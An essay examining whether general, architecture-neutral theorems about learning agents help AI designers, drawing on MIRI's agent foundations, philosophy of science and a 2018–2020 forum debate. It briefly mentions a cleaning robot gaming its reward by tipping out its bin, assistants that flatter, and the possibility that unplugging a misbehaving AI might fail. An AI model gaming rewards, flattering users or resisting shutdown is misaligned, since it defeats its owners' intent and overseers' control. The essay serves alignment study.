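# How much general claims about AI alignment can tell a designer

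## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, describe it as the technical problem of how to design, train, inspect and test highly capable systems so that they produce all the outcomes their creators want and no others. Much of the work concerns machines that do not exist yet, because researchers worry most about systems more capable than people and want safety methods ready before any company builds one. Nobody knows what such a machine will look like inside. It may be a descendant of today's language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, or run on a principle no one has thought of.

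One way around this ignorance is to look for claims that are true of every possible learning system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was early to take this kind of approach. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a set of MIRI papers from 2014 and 2015, explains that its researchers chose to work on basic concepts and theory because they knew little about the design of future superintelligent systems.

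The idea still has supporters now that language models have arrived. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI safety researcher Adam Tauman Kalai founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) to work out safety properties in advance. Asked how science can study something that does not exist, the institute points to "the principles and constraints that any system has to satisfy". It follows the example of cryptography, which in RESI's account matured when researchers stopped patching broken ciphers and analysed what can and cannot be done under explicit assumptions. Resolution, another new nonprofit, wants grounds for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence, and doubts that the experimental programmes at AI companies will provide them.

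A mathematical approach need not be general, though. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute that September, asks how to examine the numbers inside a neural network and extract what the network has learned. His question is about one family of machines, neural networks.

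Critics of fully general claims argue that anything true of every possible learning system is true of both safe and dangerous ones, so it cannot help a designer choose between them. They think usable guidance needs premises about the particular system's architecture, training or data. Defenders reply that general claims still rule out whole classes of design. If there is a proof that no system with one feature can have a certain property, designers need not try to combine the two. Defenders add that general claims help researchers decide what to look for, because a proof that every capable system contains a certain structure is a reason to search for that structure in a real one.

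### The terms

A learning system is any system whose behaviour depends on data or feedback it has received, however it is built. A spam filter that changes its judgements when users mark messages as junk is a learning system, and so is a dog that has learned to sit. A system's architecture is its components and the connections between them. A transformer (the network design behind today's language models) with 48 layers is one architecture. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a chain of yes-or-no questions, is another. Either could be used to filter spam.

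A policy is the rule an agent (a system that chooses actions) uses to pick its next action, given what it has observed. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, uses the example of a thermostat, which turns the heating on when the temperature is below a set point and off when it is above. A policy describes only behaviour, so a thermostat with a metal strip that bends with heat and one with a microchip running software can follow exactly the same policy.

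Reward functions and utility functions are both common in this field, and people often confuse them. A reward function gives the score that a system receives in training, or the score that a formal model assigns to states of the world. A cleaning robot might get one point for each piece of litter it drops into a bin. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, their utility function could assign 3 to tea, 2 to coffee and 1 to water. The numbers 30, 20 and 10 would record the same order. The reward comes from whoever trains the system, while the utility function describes somebody's preferences, and the two can differ greatly. A robot that tips out the bin and refills it earns many points, but its owner would rank that outcome near the bottom. The definition of the robot's reward function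 does not determine whether the robot itself comes to prefer high scores.

The design space is the set of options open to the person building a system. For example, someone building a spam filter who can choose among three architectures, two sets of training messages and two ways of collecting feedback has a design space of twelve possible filters. The design content of a claim is how much it narrows that space for a builder who wants a given result. A claim that rules out six of the twelve filters has more design content than a claim that rules out one.

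The space of all possible AI designs is too large to picture. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, supposes that a designer faces at least a billion yes-or-no choices, which makes at least 2^1,000,000,000 distinct designs. All the humans who ever lived would fit inside a single tiny dot in that space. The entry suggests that the answer to most questions about what "AI" will do may be that it depends on the exact design.

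An architecture-neutral claim does not depend on how a system was built. For example, suppose two people receive the same newsletter, and one wants it while the other considers it junk. A filter that has access only to the message text, and no information about the recipient, cannot reliably satisfy both, whether it is a decision tree or a transformer, and however large it is. Applying this claim to a particular product requires a system-specific premise, which is a fact about that system's architecture, training or data. Here the premise is that the product has access only to the text. Someone has to inspect the product to find out whether this is true, because a theorem about filters in general cannot establish it.

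The newsletter example is also a conditional claim, which has the form "every system with feature A has property B". Its scope, the set of systems it is about, is filters that see only text. Conditional claims are far less exposed to counterexamples than claims about everything, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, warned against in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008). Even if we consider only minds whose makeup fits into a trillion bits, a claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true.

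The count measures how many cases a claim has to hold in, not how likely the claim is to fail. A valid proof covers every case at once, and designs that share a relevant feature will all satisfy the claim or all violate it. Still, the warning is a good one for claims that rest on intuition. Yudkowsky argued that people who feel sure what any mind would do have usually imagined themselves in its place.

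### Four ways for a claim to be general

"General" is an ambiguous word here, because a claim can be general over at least four different things.

A general claim about AI alignment may hold across architectures, whatever the system's components. It may hold across training methods, such as imitating text, trial and error with rewards, or a process resembling evolution. It may hold across goals, meaning what the system is trying to achieve or the tasks it has to perform. It may also hold across environments, meaning the surroundings in which the system acts, including how much of them it can observe.

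A claim can be broad in one of these respects and narrow in another. Some of the clearest examples come from work on world models. A world model here is an agent's internal estimate of the probability P(s′|s,a) that taking action a in state s will lead to state s′. As Nayebi recounts, Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that certain capable agents must contain such a model. The result applies to agents that see the full state of their environment and whose probability of success, on every goal in a sufficiently rich family of multi-step tasks, is at least a specified fraction of the best achievable. Nayebi has since proved a related result for agents that see only part of the state.

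Claims about training are different. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), starts from the possibility that a model does well on its training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, yet acts unsafely in a different setting. One cause the institute lists is a misspecified reward, as with the litter robot. The table compares these claims with Arbital's template for a claim about all minds and a simple fact about transformers.

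| Claim | Architectures | Training methods | Goals | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible mind has property P (Arbital's template) | Any | Any | Any | Any |
| A capable agent must contain a world model (Richens and colleagues) | Any | Any | Must do well on every goal in a rich family of multi-step tasks | Fully observed |
| A capable agent must retain certain predictive information (Nayebi) | Any | Any | Small average shortfall on specified test tasks | May be partly hidden |
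| A model can do well on its training loss and act unsafely elsewhere (UK AISI) | Any that can learn from a loss | Those that reduce a loss | Any | Settings that differ from training |
| A transformer without outside memory cannot use text beyond its input window | Transformers with a fixed window | Any | Any | Any |

The theorem of Richens and colleagues has "any" in two of its four cells, but it does not cover every system. It does not cover a thermostat, for example. Nayebi shows that a system can succeed at one-step goals without a world model, since a simple reactive rule can keep a room warm without predicting anything. The theorem needs no condition on architecture because its condition on goals is so demanding. An agent that succeeds at so many long tasks must contain a world model, however its makers built it.

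Nayebi's own result relaxes two conditions by allowing the environment to be partly hidden and the agent to do badly on some tasks, as long as its average shortfall stays small. Different hidden rules can produce identical observations, so even a competent agent may be unable to tell which rules are true. But it must retain information that helps it judge which observable consequences of its actions are more likely, to the extent that the tasks depend on that judgement.

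The claim about transformers, by contrast, covers only one architecture but holds for every training method, goal and environment used with it. A builder who has already chosen transformers can apply it immediately, but other builders can learn from it only about that option.

Some conditions fit none of the four columns. For example, Richens and colleagues also assume a deterministic policy, one that always picks the same action in the same situation. A chatbot that chooses its words partly at random does not meet this condition, although the same network often can if its settings are changed. So a product may fail a theorem's premises even when none of them concern architecture, and someone has to check each one.

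The four kinds of generality also help to distinguish complaints that a theorem is too general. One person may mean that the theorem leaves out how the network is laid out, and another that it leaves out how the system learned. A fact about the number of layers would address only the first complaint.

### Agent foundations, the usual target

Most versions of the objection concern agent foundations, which is research that seeks a mathematical theory of reasoning and agency independent of current AI methods. Altair (2023), in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, compares the hoped-for theory to Newton's *Principia*, which allowed people to answer questions about the motion of physical objects. Altair's rough description is that an agent does something like maximising a utility function, and has something like a world model and a boundary with inputs and outputs. The research is meant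 to replace these approximations with definitions, and eventually to let people determine whether a machine-learning system is an agent or contains one.

The programme also includes decision theory, which studies how an agent ought to choose, and logical uncertainty, which concerns degrees of belief in mathematical statements that one has neither proved nor refuted. Rice and Manheim call the programme "highly reliable agent designs" and describe it as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

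Agent foundations research attracts the objection because it deliberately covers many architectures. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, calls the nature of agents "substrate-independent", meaning that the underlying material or mechanism does not matter, and finds it hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant. Altair argues that powerful agents do not exist yet and that existing models do not display the phenomenon in question. Altair also leaves theorems about specific transformer architectures to other people, but still requires that the research could apply to machine learning. In a long reply beneath the essay, a commenter asks why anyone should expect a theory that offers nothing about current AI or humans to be useful for the first powerful systems.

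MIRI has also worked with a narrower scope. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) ask which design principles would best keep learning systems aligned with their operators' interests as the systems grow more intelligent and autonomous. They focus on specifying the right objective function (the quantity a system works to increase or reduce) and avoiding harm when it does not quite match what the designer wanted. Such an agenda assumes something about how the system gets its goals but leaves the architecture largely open.

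People disagree about how much the programme promises, and Rice and Manheim distinguish two ambitions. Let P(x) stand for "we can understand and predict how system x will act in a satisfying way". Building a safe agent from first principles requires a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one advanced system. Predicting whatever the industry produces requires P(x) to be true for every x, including systems whose inner workings nobody understands.

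Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for the more ambitious goal, though some critics seemed to attribute it to MIRI's researchers. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, says he is working towards it. Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on alignment theory, thought it too ambitious. In a comment on riceissa (2020), *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, the forum post that the paper grew from, Kosoy pointed out that analysing arbitrary code is almost always intractable, so a theorist would need at least some constraints on the agent's design. This exchange was part of a longer debate, from 2018 to 2020, over whether engineers could build on a general theory of agents at all.

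The worry also appears outside that programme and those years. *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, a set of slides by Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, lists among its discussion questions whether researchers go back and forth "a bit too easily" between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's language models.

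## Why a claim that covers more systems says less about each

The critics' argument rests on the fact that adding systems to a class can remove properties that all its members share, but can't add any. If the class contains only one particular transformer with 48 layers, the shared properties include everything that is true of that network, down to the value of each parameter. If we add all other transformers, the members no longer share those values or the 48 layers, but they still share whatever makes a network a transformer. If we add decision trees as well, the members no longer share that either.

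If a larger class D includes all of C, every property in T(D) is also in T(C), because whatever is true of everything in D is true of everything in C. Enlarging a class therefore never adds a shared property. It always removes at least one, membership in the old class, but it may not remove any that a designer cares about.

Now let D be the set of all designs open to a builder. Every design in D, safe or dangerous, has every property in T(D), so none of these properties is a reason to choose one design over another. For example, all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over all possible problems (the no-free-lunch theorem), so this result is no reason to prefer one algorithm.

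### Popper's orbits

The philosopher of science Karl Popper (1959) seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He measures a law's content by the observations that would refute it, so a wider law has more content than a narrower one because it rules out more. Scientific laws fall between tautologies, which rule out nothing, and contradictions, which rule out everything.

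Popper's example combines two subjects with two predicates to make four possible laws. The subject is either all heavenly bodies that move in closed orbits or only the planets, and the predicate is either "moves in a circle" or "moves in an ellipse". A circle is a special kind of ellipse, so "circle" is the more precise predicate. The law that all these bodies move in circles entails the other three and is the easiest to refute. A comet on an elongated orbit would refute it but not the law that planets move in circles.

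The two arguments are compatible because they hold different things fixed. Popper keeps the predicate the same, widens the subject, and finds that the law now forbids more. The set argument requires the claim to stay true, which can leave fewer predicates available as the subject widens. Someone who had studied only Venus, whose orbit is very nearly circular, might call the orbit a "circle". To include Halley's comet, which follows a long thin ellipse, they would have to use the weaker term "ellipse". Widening a claim adds content if the same predicate still holds, but keeping the claim true usually requires a weaker one.

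Popper's scheme does not settle whether such a swap gains or loses content overall. A planet on an elongated ellipse would refute the law that planets move in circles, but not the law that all heavenly bodies move in ellipses. A comet on an egg-shaped path would refute the second law but not the first. Neither law entails the other, so Popper treats them as not comparable.

A designer, however, can often compare them. Popper was writing about scientists, who want laws that they can test severely, and a law about all heavenly bodies gives them more chances to find it false. A designer has one system to build and gains little from what a claim rules out for other systems. Similarly, someone who cares only about planets would learn more from hearing that their orbits are circles, if that were true, than from hearing that they are ellipses. Broad claims are more useful to people who, like MIRI's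 researchers, do not know which design they will have to deal with.

### An example with sixteen designs

Suppose a company is building an assistant to answer customers' questions and wants to avoid one fault, flattery. It must decide whether the assistant will keep learning after release (feature 1), learn from customers' ratings (feature 2), train on examples of polite disagreement (feature 3) and remember earlier conversations (feature 4). These four yes-or-no choices give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible designs. The claims below are invented to show how the counting works.

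We can measure the design content of a claim in bits as log2(16 / n), where n is the number of designs left after the company applies the claim. Each bit halves the number of designs. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) proposed a similar measure to calculate how much information a sentence in a simple formal language carries (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Semantic Conceptions of Information*).

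| Claim | Designs it applies to | Designs left for a company avoiding flattery | Design content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every design uses energy | 16 | 16 | 0 bits |
| Every design with features 1 and 2 flatters | 4 | 12 | 0.42 bits |
| Every design without feature 3 flatters | 8 | 8 | 1 bit |
| Every design flatters | 16 | 0 | No finite value |

The claim about energy is true and may matter for the electricity bill, but it rules out none of the 16 designs. The claim about features 1 and 2 rules out the four designs that have both, though the other 12 may still flatter for some other reason. The claim about feature 3 rules out eight designs. If the company accepts both claims about features, six designs remain and the total content is 1.42 bits. The content of each claim can be added to the other's because they concern different choices.

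If every design flatters, none is left, and the formula would require dividing by zero. In Popper's terms, this claim forbids more than the other claims about flattery. Yet it doesn't help the company rank the 16 designs, because all of them flatter. The company learns only that it must look outside these designs, perhaps by finding a fifth design choice it had not considered, accept flattery, or give up the product. Impossibility results that exclude every design in a class leave a builder with the same three options.

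The number of designs a claim covers therefore does not by itself determine its design content. The claim about energy and the claim that every design flatters both cover all 16 designs, but the first removes none of them and the second removes all of them. The three claims about flattery cover 4, 8 and 16 designs, and each wider claim removes more, as we would expect from Popper's argument. The critics' complaint is correct for the claim about energy, but it does not apply to the two narrower claims about flattery, which remove some designs and leave others.

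How much information a claim provides also depends on what the company has already decided. If it has committed itself to feature 1, eight designs remain, and the claim about features 1 and 2 removes four of them, which makes it worth a full bit. If the company has already rejected feature 1, the claim removes none of the remaining designs and provides no information.

Counting also treats all designs as equally valuable, which they rarely are. If customers will pay only for an assistant with features 1 and 2, the claim worth 0.42 bits rules out every product the company could sell.

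### Conditional claims and the facts they need

The two claims that leave the company with a choice are conditional, and conditional claims are the main way around the set argument. They are true of all 16 designs, since a design without feature 1 trivially satisfies "if it has features 1 and 2, it flatters". Popper writes all four laws about orbits in the same form, such as "if it is the orbit of a planet, it is an ellipse". A conditional that is true of every design cannot distinguish any two of them until somebody adds that one has both features and the other does not.

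This added fact is the system-specific premise. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) argues that a scientist explains an event by deducing a description of it from general laws and statements of the particular conditions. The system-specific premise is one of those statements. The paper's first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, in which the mercury drops briefly and then rises. The laws describe how glass and mercury expand with heat and how slowly glass conducts it. The conditions are that this thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that it is now in hot water. The mercury drops because the glass warms and expands first, making more room inside, and rises because it then expands by more than the glass did. The same scheme works for prediction if the scientist has the laws and conditions before the event.

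For the assistant, the law is that every design with features 1 and 2 flatters, and the conditions are that this product has both features. It follows that the product flatters. If the company knows only that the product has feature 1, it can still derive the narrower advice not to add feature 2.

Popper has a similar example in which a thread breaks, and in a footnote he divides the explanation into two laws and two facts. The first law is that every thread of a given structure (material, thickness and so on) has some weight above which it breaks. The second is that for threads of one particular structure, that weight is one pound. The facts are that this thread has that structure and that someone will hang two pounds from it. The first law covers all threads, but we learn from it only that a breaking weight exists. The number comes from the second law, which somebody has to establish for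 that kind of thread. Knowledge about one architecture often has the same place in an argument about AI, between a theorem about all systems and a fact about a single product.

A law that covers many systems can still be precise if it contains variables. Hempel and Oppenheim point out that Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the Earth. In Newton's theory, the acceleration of a falling object at the surface of a body is GM/R², where M is the body's mass, R is its radius and G is a constant. This is about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth and 1.6 on the Moon. Galileo's law is more convenient on Earth, but its number is wrong on the Moon. Newton's theory works in both places, given the right M and R.

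This is a good argument for general theory, because people can apply such a theory to systems that did not exist when they developed it. But Altair's comparison between agent foundations and Newton's *Principia* holds up only if the finished theory contains quantities that researchers can measure in a real machine. A conditional claim is of little practical use if nobody can find out whether its condition is met. An outside inspector may not be able to tell how the assistant learned, even though the company that builds it knows which features it chose.

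Particular facts are not enough either. Hempel and Oppenheim describe a car that turned over "because" a tyre blew out at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone, since many cars survive a burst tyre. The explanation lacks both a law and an adequate account of the conditions. Critics who want premises about a specific system therefore also need some general claims, at least about systems of that kind. Someone who knows that an assistant has features 1 and 2 can't predict flattery without also knowing what those features lead to.

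Many claims about real systems hold only for a percentage of cases. Hempel's *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962) distinguishes inductive explanation from deductive explanation. If 90 percent of designs with features 1 and 2 flatter users, the company cannot deduce that its own design with those features will. The claim gives it a reason to avoid such designs but does not rule them out.

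### Tradeoffs between generality, realism and precision

Scientists who build models face a related problem. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the ecologist Richard Levins argued that biologists had to simplify their models and could not maximise generality, realism and precision all at once. His example was a model of several species that compete, evolve and respond to a changing environment. A faithful version might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measured quantities, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Even good computers of the time could not have solved the equations, and the solution would have meant nothing to a human reader.

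Levins described three strategies, each of which gives up one of these qualities:

- Many fishery biologists gave up generality. They measured the few quantities that mattered for their own species in the short term, and made exact predictions about it.
- Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism. They used general equations for predators and prey that ignored time lags and the animals' physical condition, much as a physicist might ignore friction.
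- Levins and the ecologist Robert MacArthur preferred to give up precision. They assumed only that one quantity rises or falls with another, and predicted differences such as those between tropical and temperate species.

The world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues comes closest to the physicists' strategy, because its definite result depends on the idealised assumption that the agent sees its whole environment.

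A simplified model's results may come from the world or from the simplifications. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways, and trusting what they agree on. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For example, three quite different models all implied that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broader range of conditions.

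Other results did not hold up under this treatment. A standard equation for population growth is dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is the population size, r is its natural growth rate and K is the number the environment can support. Biologists had derived from it that a higher r leads to a smaller average population. Levins pointed out that this can reverse if we add a term −px for deaths from an outside predator. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, that is 500 when r is 0.2 and 800 when r is 0.5. The original result depended on the details of one equation, although it had looked like a fact about populations. A theorem about agents in general can have the same weakness if it rests on a convenient assumption that real systems do not meet.

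General models also lose information by grouping different causes under one heading. In Levins's models, changes over time, patchy habitats and scarce food all count as "uncertainty". A biologist who knows only that an environment is uncertain needs a more detailed model to find out which of these is responsible. Levins concluded that general models are necessary for understanding nature but not sufficient.

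Philosophers have since argued about whether these tradeoffs are unavoidable. According to Odenbaugh, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that in some cases the three qualities cannot vary independently, which would undermine the idea that they must trade off. Odenbaugh replied that Levins was describing how people build models, given their human limitations, as well as the models' formal properties. Levins gave a similar answer and added that he never meant his list of three strategies to be complete. *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* uses three case studies to argue that another modelling tradeoff depends heavily on context and is not a strict theoretical limit.

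John Matthewson and Michael Weisberg (2009) made the question more precise by distinguishing kinds of tradeoff. In a strict tradeoff, more of one quality always means less of the other. In a weaker kind, both qualities cannot increase together, but one can increase while the other stays the same. They also distinguished generality over systems that actually exist from generality over all possible systems.

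Making a model more precise always reduces the number of possible systems it fits, but not necessarily the number of actual ones. Suppose a biologist narrows a model's growth rate from "between 1 and 3 percent" to "between 1 and 2 percent". The model now fits fewer possible populations. But if no real population grows faster than 2 percent, the model still fits every real population it fitted before.

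Making a claim about every possible learning system more precise always excludes some of those systems. A researcher who only wants to cover the systems that companies actually build can often make a claim more precise without excluding any of them, but the claim may not cover the next system they build.

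## Whether engineers can build on a general theory of agents

Researchers who want to cover machines that nobody has designed yet still have a reason to look for a general theory of agents. A long online debate about whether engineers could use such a theory began in September 2018, when the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality". A wiki entry on the debate is titled *Something like realism about rationality* because the participants also disagreed about what the dispute was.

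Ngo compared intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness. Physicists have an exact equation for momentum and can prove things about it. Fitness is roughly the number of descendants an organism can expect to leave. Biologists need the concept, but they can't write a simple equation that gives an animal's fitness from its traits, because the answer depends on its whole body, genes and surroundings. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be more like momentum. Ngo thought it was more like fitness, partly because intelligence looks messy in humans, animals and neural networks.

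Ngo accepted that biologists' mathematical models of evolution are true, but said they don't help anyone build better birds. We might learn from them that species evolve faster when there are predators, or that sexually reproducing species adapt faster to new environments. Ngo's equivalents for AI were that agents achieve less when other agents oppose them, and that agents with more computing power do better in unfamiliar environments. Ngo did not think conclusions like these were very useful for safety.

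It is hard to disagree about those two statements. Like the claim that every design uses energy, neither helps someone choose between two ways of training an assistant with the same computing budget. But Ngo picked the examples, and two unhelpful results can't establish that every general result will be unhelpful. The theory of evolution also explains why animals make sacrifices for their relatives and why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective, and doctors can act on the second explanation.

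### Cars, codes and the source of the danger

Vanessa Kosoy replied that birds are a confusing example because anyone who wants a better bird starts from an existing, complicated animal. Building something like a bird from scratch might well require a general theory of machines that maintain and copy themselves. Kosoy also said that mathematical models of evolution might help someone build a better evolution. That is closer to AI development than building birds is, because developers choose a training process that finds a neural network's parameters instead of setting them by hand. A theory of such processes could help developers even if it contained nothing about any particular network.

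Kosoy preferred the example of a car. Engineers who know mechanics, chemistry and thermodynamics do much better than people who work by trial and error, especially at preventing explosions too rare to show up in affordable tests. Suppose a fault makes one car in 100,000 explode. A company that tests 1,000 cars has a 99 percent chance of seeing no explosion, but if it then sells a million cars, about ten will explode. Someone who understands how fuel burns might find the fault by analyzing the design.

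Kosoy's car example shows that very general theories can be useful to builders, since mechanics applies to planets as well as cars. But these theories are also extremely precise, and engineers can measure the quantities they need, such as the temperature at which a fuel ignites. A sceptic can accept the example and still doubt that a theory of agents would be as precise or that its quantities could be measured.

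Kosoy's other example was cryptography, which RESI also takes as its model. People wrote in code for thousands of years with almost no theory. Even in the 1960s, Kosoy suggested, a sceptic could have called the subject too messy to theorise about. Claude Shannon had published a mathematical theory of secrecy by then, but it ignored how much computation an attacker would need. Modern cryptographers take this into account, and often argue for a protocol's security by reduction, which means proving that anyone who could break the protocol could also solve some mathematical problem, such as finding the factors of a very large number. They usually can't prove that the problem is hard, but many protocols depend on the same few conjectures, so researchers can concentrate on testing those.

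Cryptography is a good model of how theory can raise confidence without settling everything. Its proofs rest on conjectures, however, and if one of these is false, every protocol that depends on it loses its proof. Kosoy also noted that engineers have to make sure the theory's assumptions hold in the real system. This is much easier in cryptography than in AI. A cryptographer writes the protocol and knows what each step does, so the proof applies to the actual protocol from the start. The developers of a neural network know how they trained it, but they know far less about how it works.

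Kosoy argued that the level of theory needed for safety depends on the cause of the danger. Aircraft engineers need mechanics and aerodynamics to keep a plane from breaking apart, chemistry to deal with fuel hazards, and knowledge of electricity and the weather to protect against lightning. Kosoy traced the danger from AI to a very general cause, Goodhart's curse. A system that strongly optimizes an approximate measure of what people want will tend to find cases that score well on the measure but aren't what people want, as the litter robot did when it tipped out its bin. This problem does not depend on hardware or on a particular way of computing, so Kosoy concluded that safety requires a general theory of intelligence, along with more detailed knowledge of the technology and the people it serves.

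A general theory of agents may not be enough for an engineer to build on, because failures with a common cause can need different remedies. Every fire needs oxygen, but water puts out burning wood and makes burning oil worse, so someone who knows only what fires have in common will not know when to use water. Some failures of AI systems may also come from quirks of one training method, which a theory of all agents would not cover.

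Ngo later restated the objection. Biologists can say that one animal is fitter than another, but "perfect fitness" doesn't mean anything, and perfect intelligence might not either. If so, it is a mistake to study agents in the limit of unlimited intelligence, as people do with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no computer could run. Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, answered that researchers in agent foundations had inherited the ideal of perfect rationality from decision theory and were trying to break it down into something that fits the physical world. Demski's example was logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements that a computer could in principle run, though it would need an enormous amount of computing power.

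Ngo has since changed position, endorsing something very close to the original essay's realism in a 2025 comment on Altair's *Agent foundations*. The comment added that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. It gives no argument for the change, so we have little reason to revise our view of the bird example. It also doesn't help answer a different version of the objection, which Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had put forward in the same debate.

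### Shah's argument from layers

Shah began by describing how people build complicated things in layers of abstraction, each of which lets its users ignore most of what happens underneath. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can expect the sum of the two numbers without thinking about the chip. In C, an older language, the programmer has to remember that a very large sum may overflow the space set aside for it, but can still ignore how the circuits do addition. Programmers call an abstraction "leaky" when its users have to keep thinking about the layer below.

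Engineers can stack many layers of abstraction only if each layer almost always behaves as the layer above it assumes. A search engine depends on logic gates, the tiny circuits that combine ones and zeros, but there are too many layers in between for anyone to explain how it works in terms of gates alone. Engineers can rely on all those layers because logic gates do almost exactly what the theory predicts.

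Less precise theories can still be useful, but in Shah's view only for things they directly describe. For example, we can explain the effect of overusing antibiotics in one step, by noting that bacteria that survive the drug leave more descendants. Shah thought it would be very hard to use an imprecise theory to build something two or more levels above it.

Shah then guessed that any theory of rationality would be imprecise. As Shah understood MIRI's plan, AI researchers would use its theory to change how they do machine learning, and the new kind of machine learning would produce safe advanced AI. The theory is therefore at least two steps away from the advanced AI itself. Shah expected the theory to yield some interesting observations about AI but not much that would affect real systems.

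Research on the safety of machine learning is also imprecise, but Shah was more hopeful about it because it studies machine-learning systems directly, so it may need only one layer of imprecise theory. Similarly, someone who wants to know how antidepressants work learns more from studying their effects on animals than from studying evolutionary fitness.

Rice and Manheim define a precise theory as one that can scale to two or more levels, and an imprecise theory as one that can scale to at most one. This definition makes it trivially true that only precise theories support several levels, so the argument depends entirely on Shah's guess that a theory of rationality would not be precise.

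Manheim had objected to this definition in a comment on the forum post by Issa Rice (riceissa) that preceded the paper. Manheim wrote that every abstraction loses something, and that precise theories are better because their users can work out how much is lost. Economists, for example, know that people are not perfectly rational, but they often assume it anyway because they can begin to estimate how wrong the assumption is. They can't do this with many of the more realistic findings of psychology.

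The AI researcher Daniel Filan suggested that a theory of agents might be good enough to build on if it came with error bars. Some of the transistors in a computer can fail without stopping it, because the designers of the higher layers allowed for a certain number of failures. Filan also pointed out that people have founded companies on theories of management and governments on theories of liberty, though these theories are inexact. Shah replied that a company is only one level above a theory of management. Shah would also have been surprised to see error bars narrow enough to be useful, given that theories of deep learning did not provide them for deep learning's main successes.

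A layer can also be precise while leaving out nearly all the detail below it. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), the computer scientist Yann LeCun gives the example of the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its temperature T and the amount of gas n (R is a constant). People can use the law without knowing where any of the molecules are. LeCun thinks higher levels of description make longer-term predictions possible because they leave out details that nobody can predict. Messy details inside a neural network are therefore a weaker objection to general theory than they seem, since a gas is also messy if we try to follow every molecule. The harder problem for agent foundations is to find quantities that, like pressure and temperature, stay predictable when the other details are left out.

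### An argument with few assumptions

Demski doubted that safety required an accurate theory of everything an AI system does. People who work on computer security don't usually have an exact model of the attackers, and a system that needed one would be less secure. Instead, they look for a security argument that depends on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Demski thought a theory of agents could support arguments like this.

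The arithmetic supports Demski. If an argument depends on three assumptions and each has a 99 percent chance of being true, there is at least a 97 percent chance that all three are true. With twenty independent assumptions at 95 percent each, the chance that all are true is about 36 percent.

Shah answered that the assumptions have to be about the system somebody actually builds. If the theory is imprecise and the system is several steps away from it, the assumptions will be hard even to state, and it will be nearly impossible to be very confident in them.

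Suppose the three assumptions at 99 percent are about agents in general, and the argument also needs a fourth, that a particular trained network is an agent in the theory's sense. If we give the fourth a 60 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is at most 60 percent, however likely the other three are. More work on the general theory can't raise that limit unless it also helps someone examine the network.

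Shah's point is strong, but it does not count equally against every general claim. The claim about spam filters that see only the text of a message also depends on a fact about the real product, but an engineer can check that fact by looking at what data the product receives. Finding out whether a network has goals or a stable set of beliefs is far harder. A theorist who wants engineers to use a result therefore has a reason to state its conditions in terms of things they can inspect, even if this makes the theorem less elegant.

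Shah described the disagreement as being about whether there is a theory of rationality precise enough to support a hierarchy of abstractions, and Demski accepted that description. Shah guessed that no such theory exists and took Demski to guess that one does.

### Three cases for the research

By 2020, participants in the debate had defended and attacked several different plans under the same name. In a post, Rice distinguished three arguments for MIRI's work on agents, and those arguments depend on different kinds of theory.

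| Case | What researchers hope to get | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Deconfusion | A clearer understanding of reasoning and agency, which may stay informal | Shah: an imprecise theory is too many steps from real AI systems |
| Building an agent from the ground up | A precise theory that makes at least one advanced agent understandable | Shah: no such theory exists to be found. Daniel Dewey, of the funder Open Philanthropy: it might be too demanding to apply to practical systems |
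| Predicting any agent | A precise theory that makes every advanced agent understandable, including one built by unknown methods | The same objections, applied to a more ambitious goal |

Deconfusion means replacing muddled ideas about a subject with ones people can reason about, as mathematicians did with infinity. Rob Bensinger of MIRI commented that the first two cases sounded about right, but that nobody was likely to have a theory of every agent by the time advanced AI first appeared.

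Ngo also supported deconfusion but disagreed about the method. Ngo doubted that precise technical research was a good route to an informal theory, and wanted more cognitive science and less logic. Shah also made an exception for some deconfusion. For example, people used to say that we could just unplug an AI system if it misbehaved. Shah thinks it is useful to work out why this might fail, because that work is directly about advanced AI and doesn't depend on any intermediate layer.

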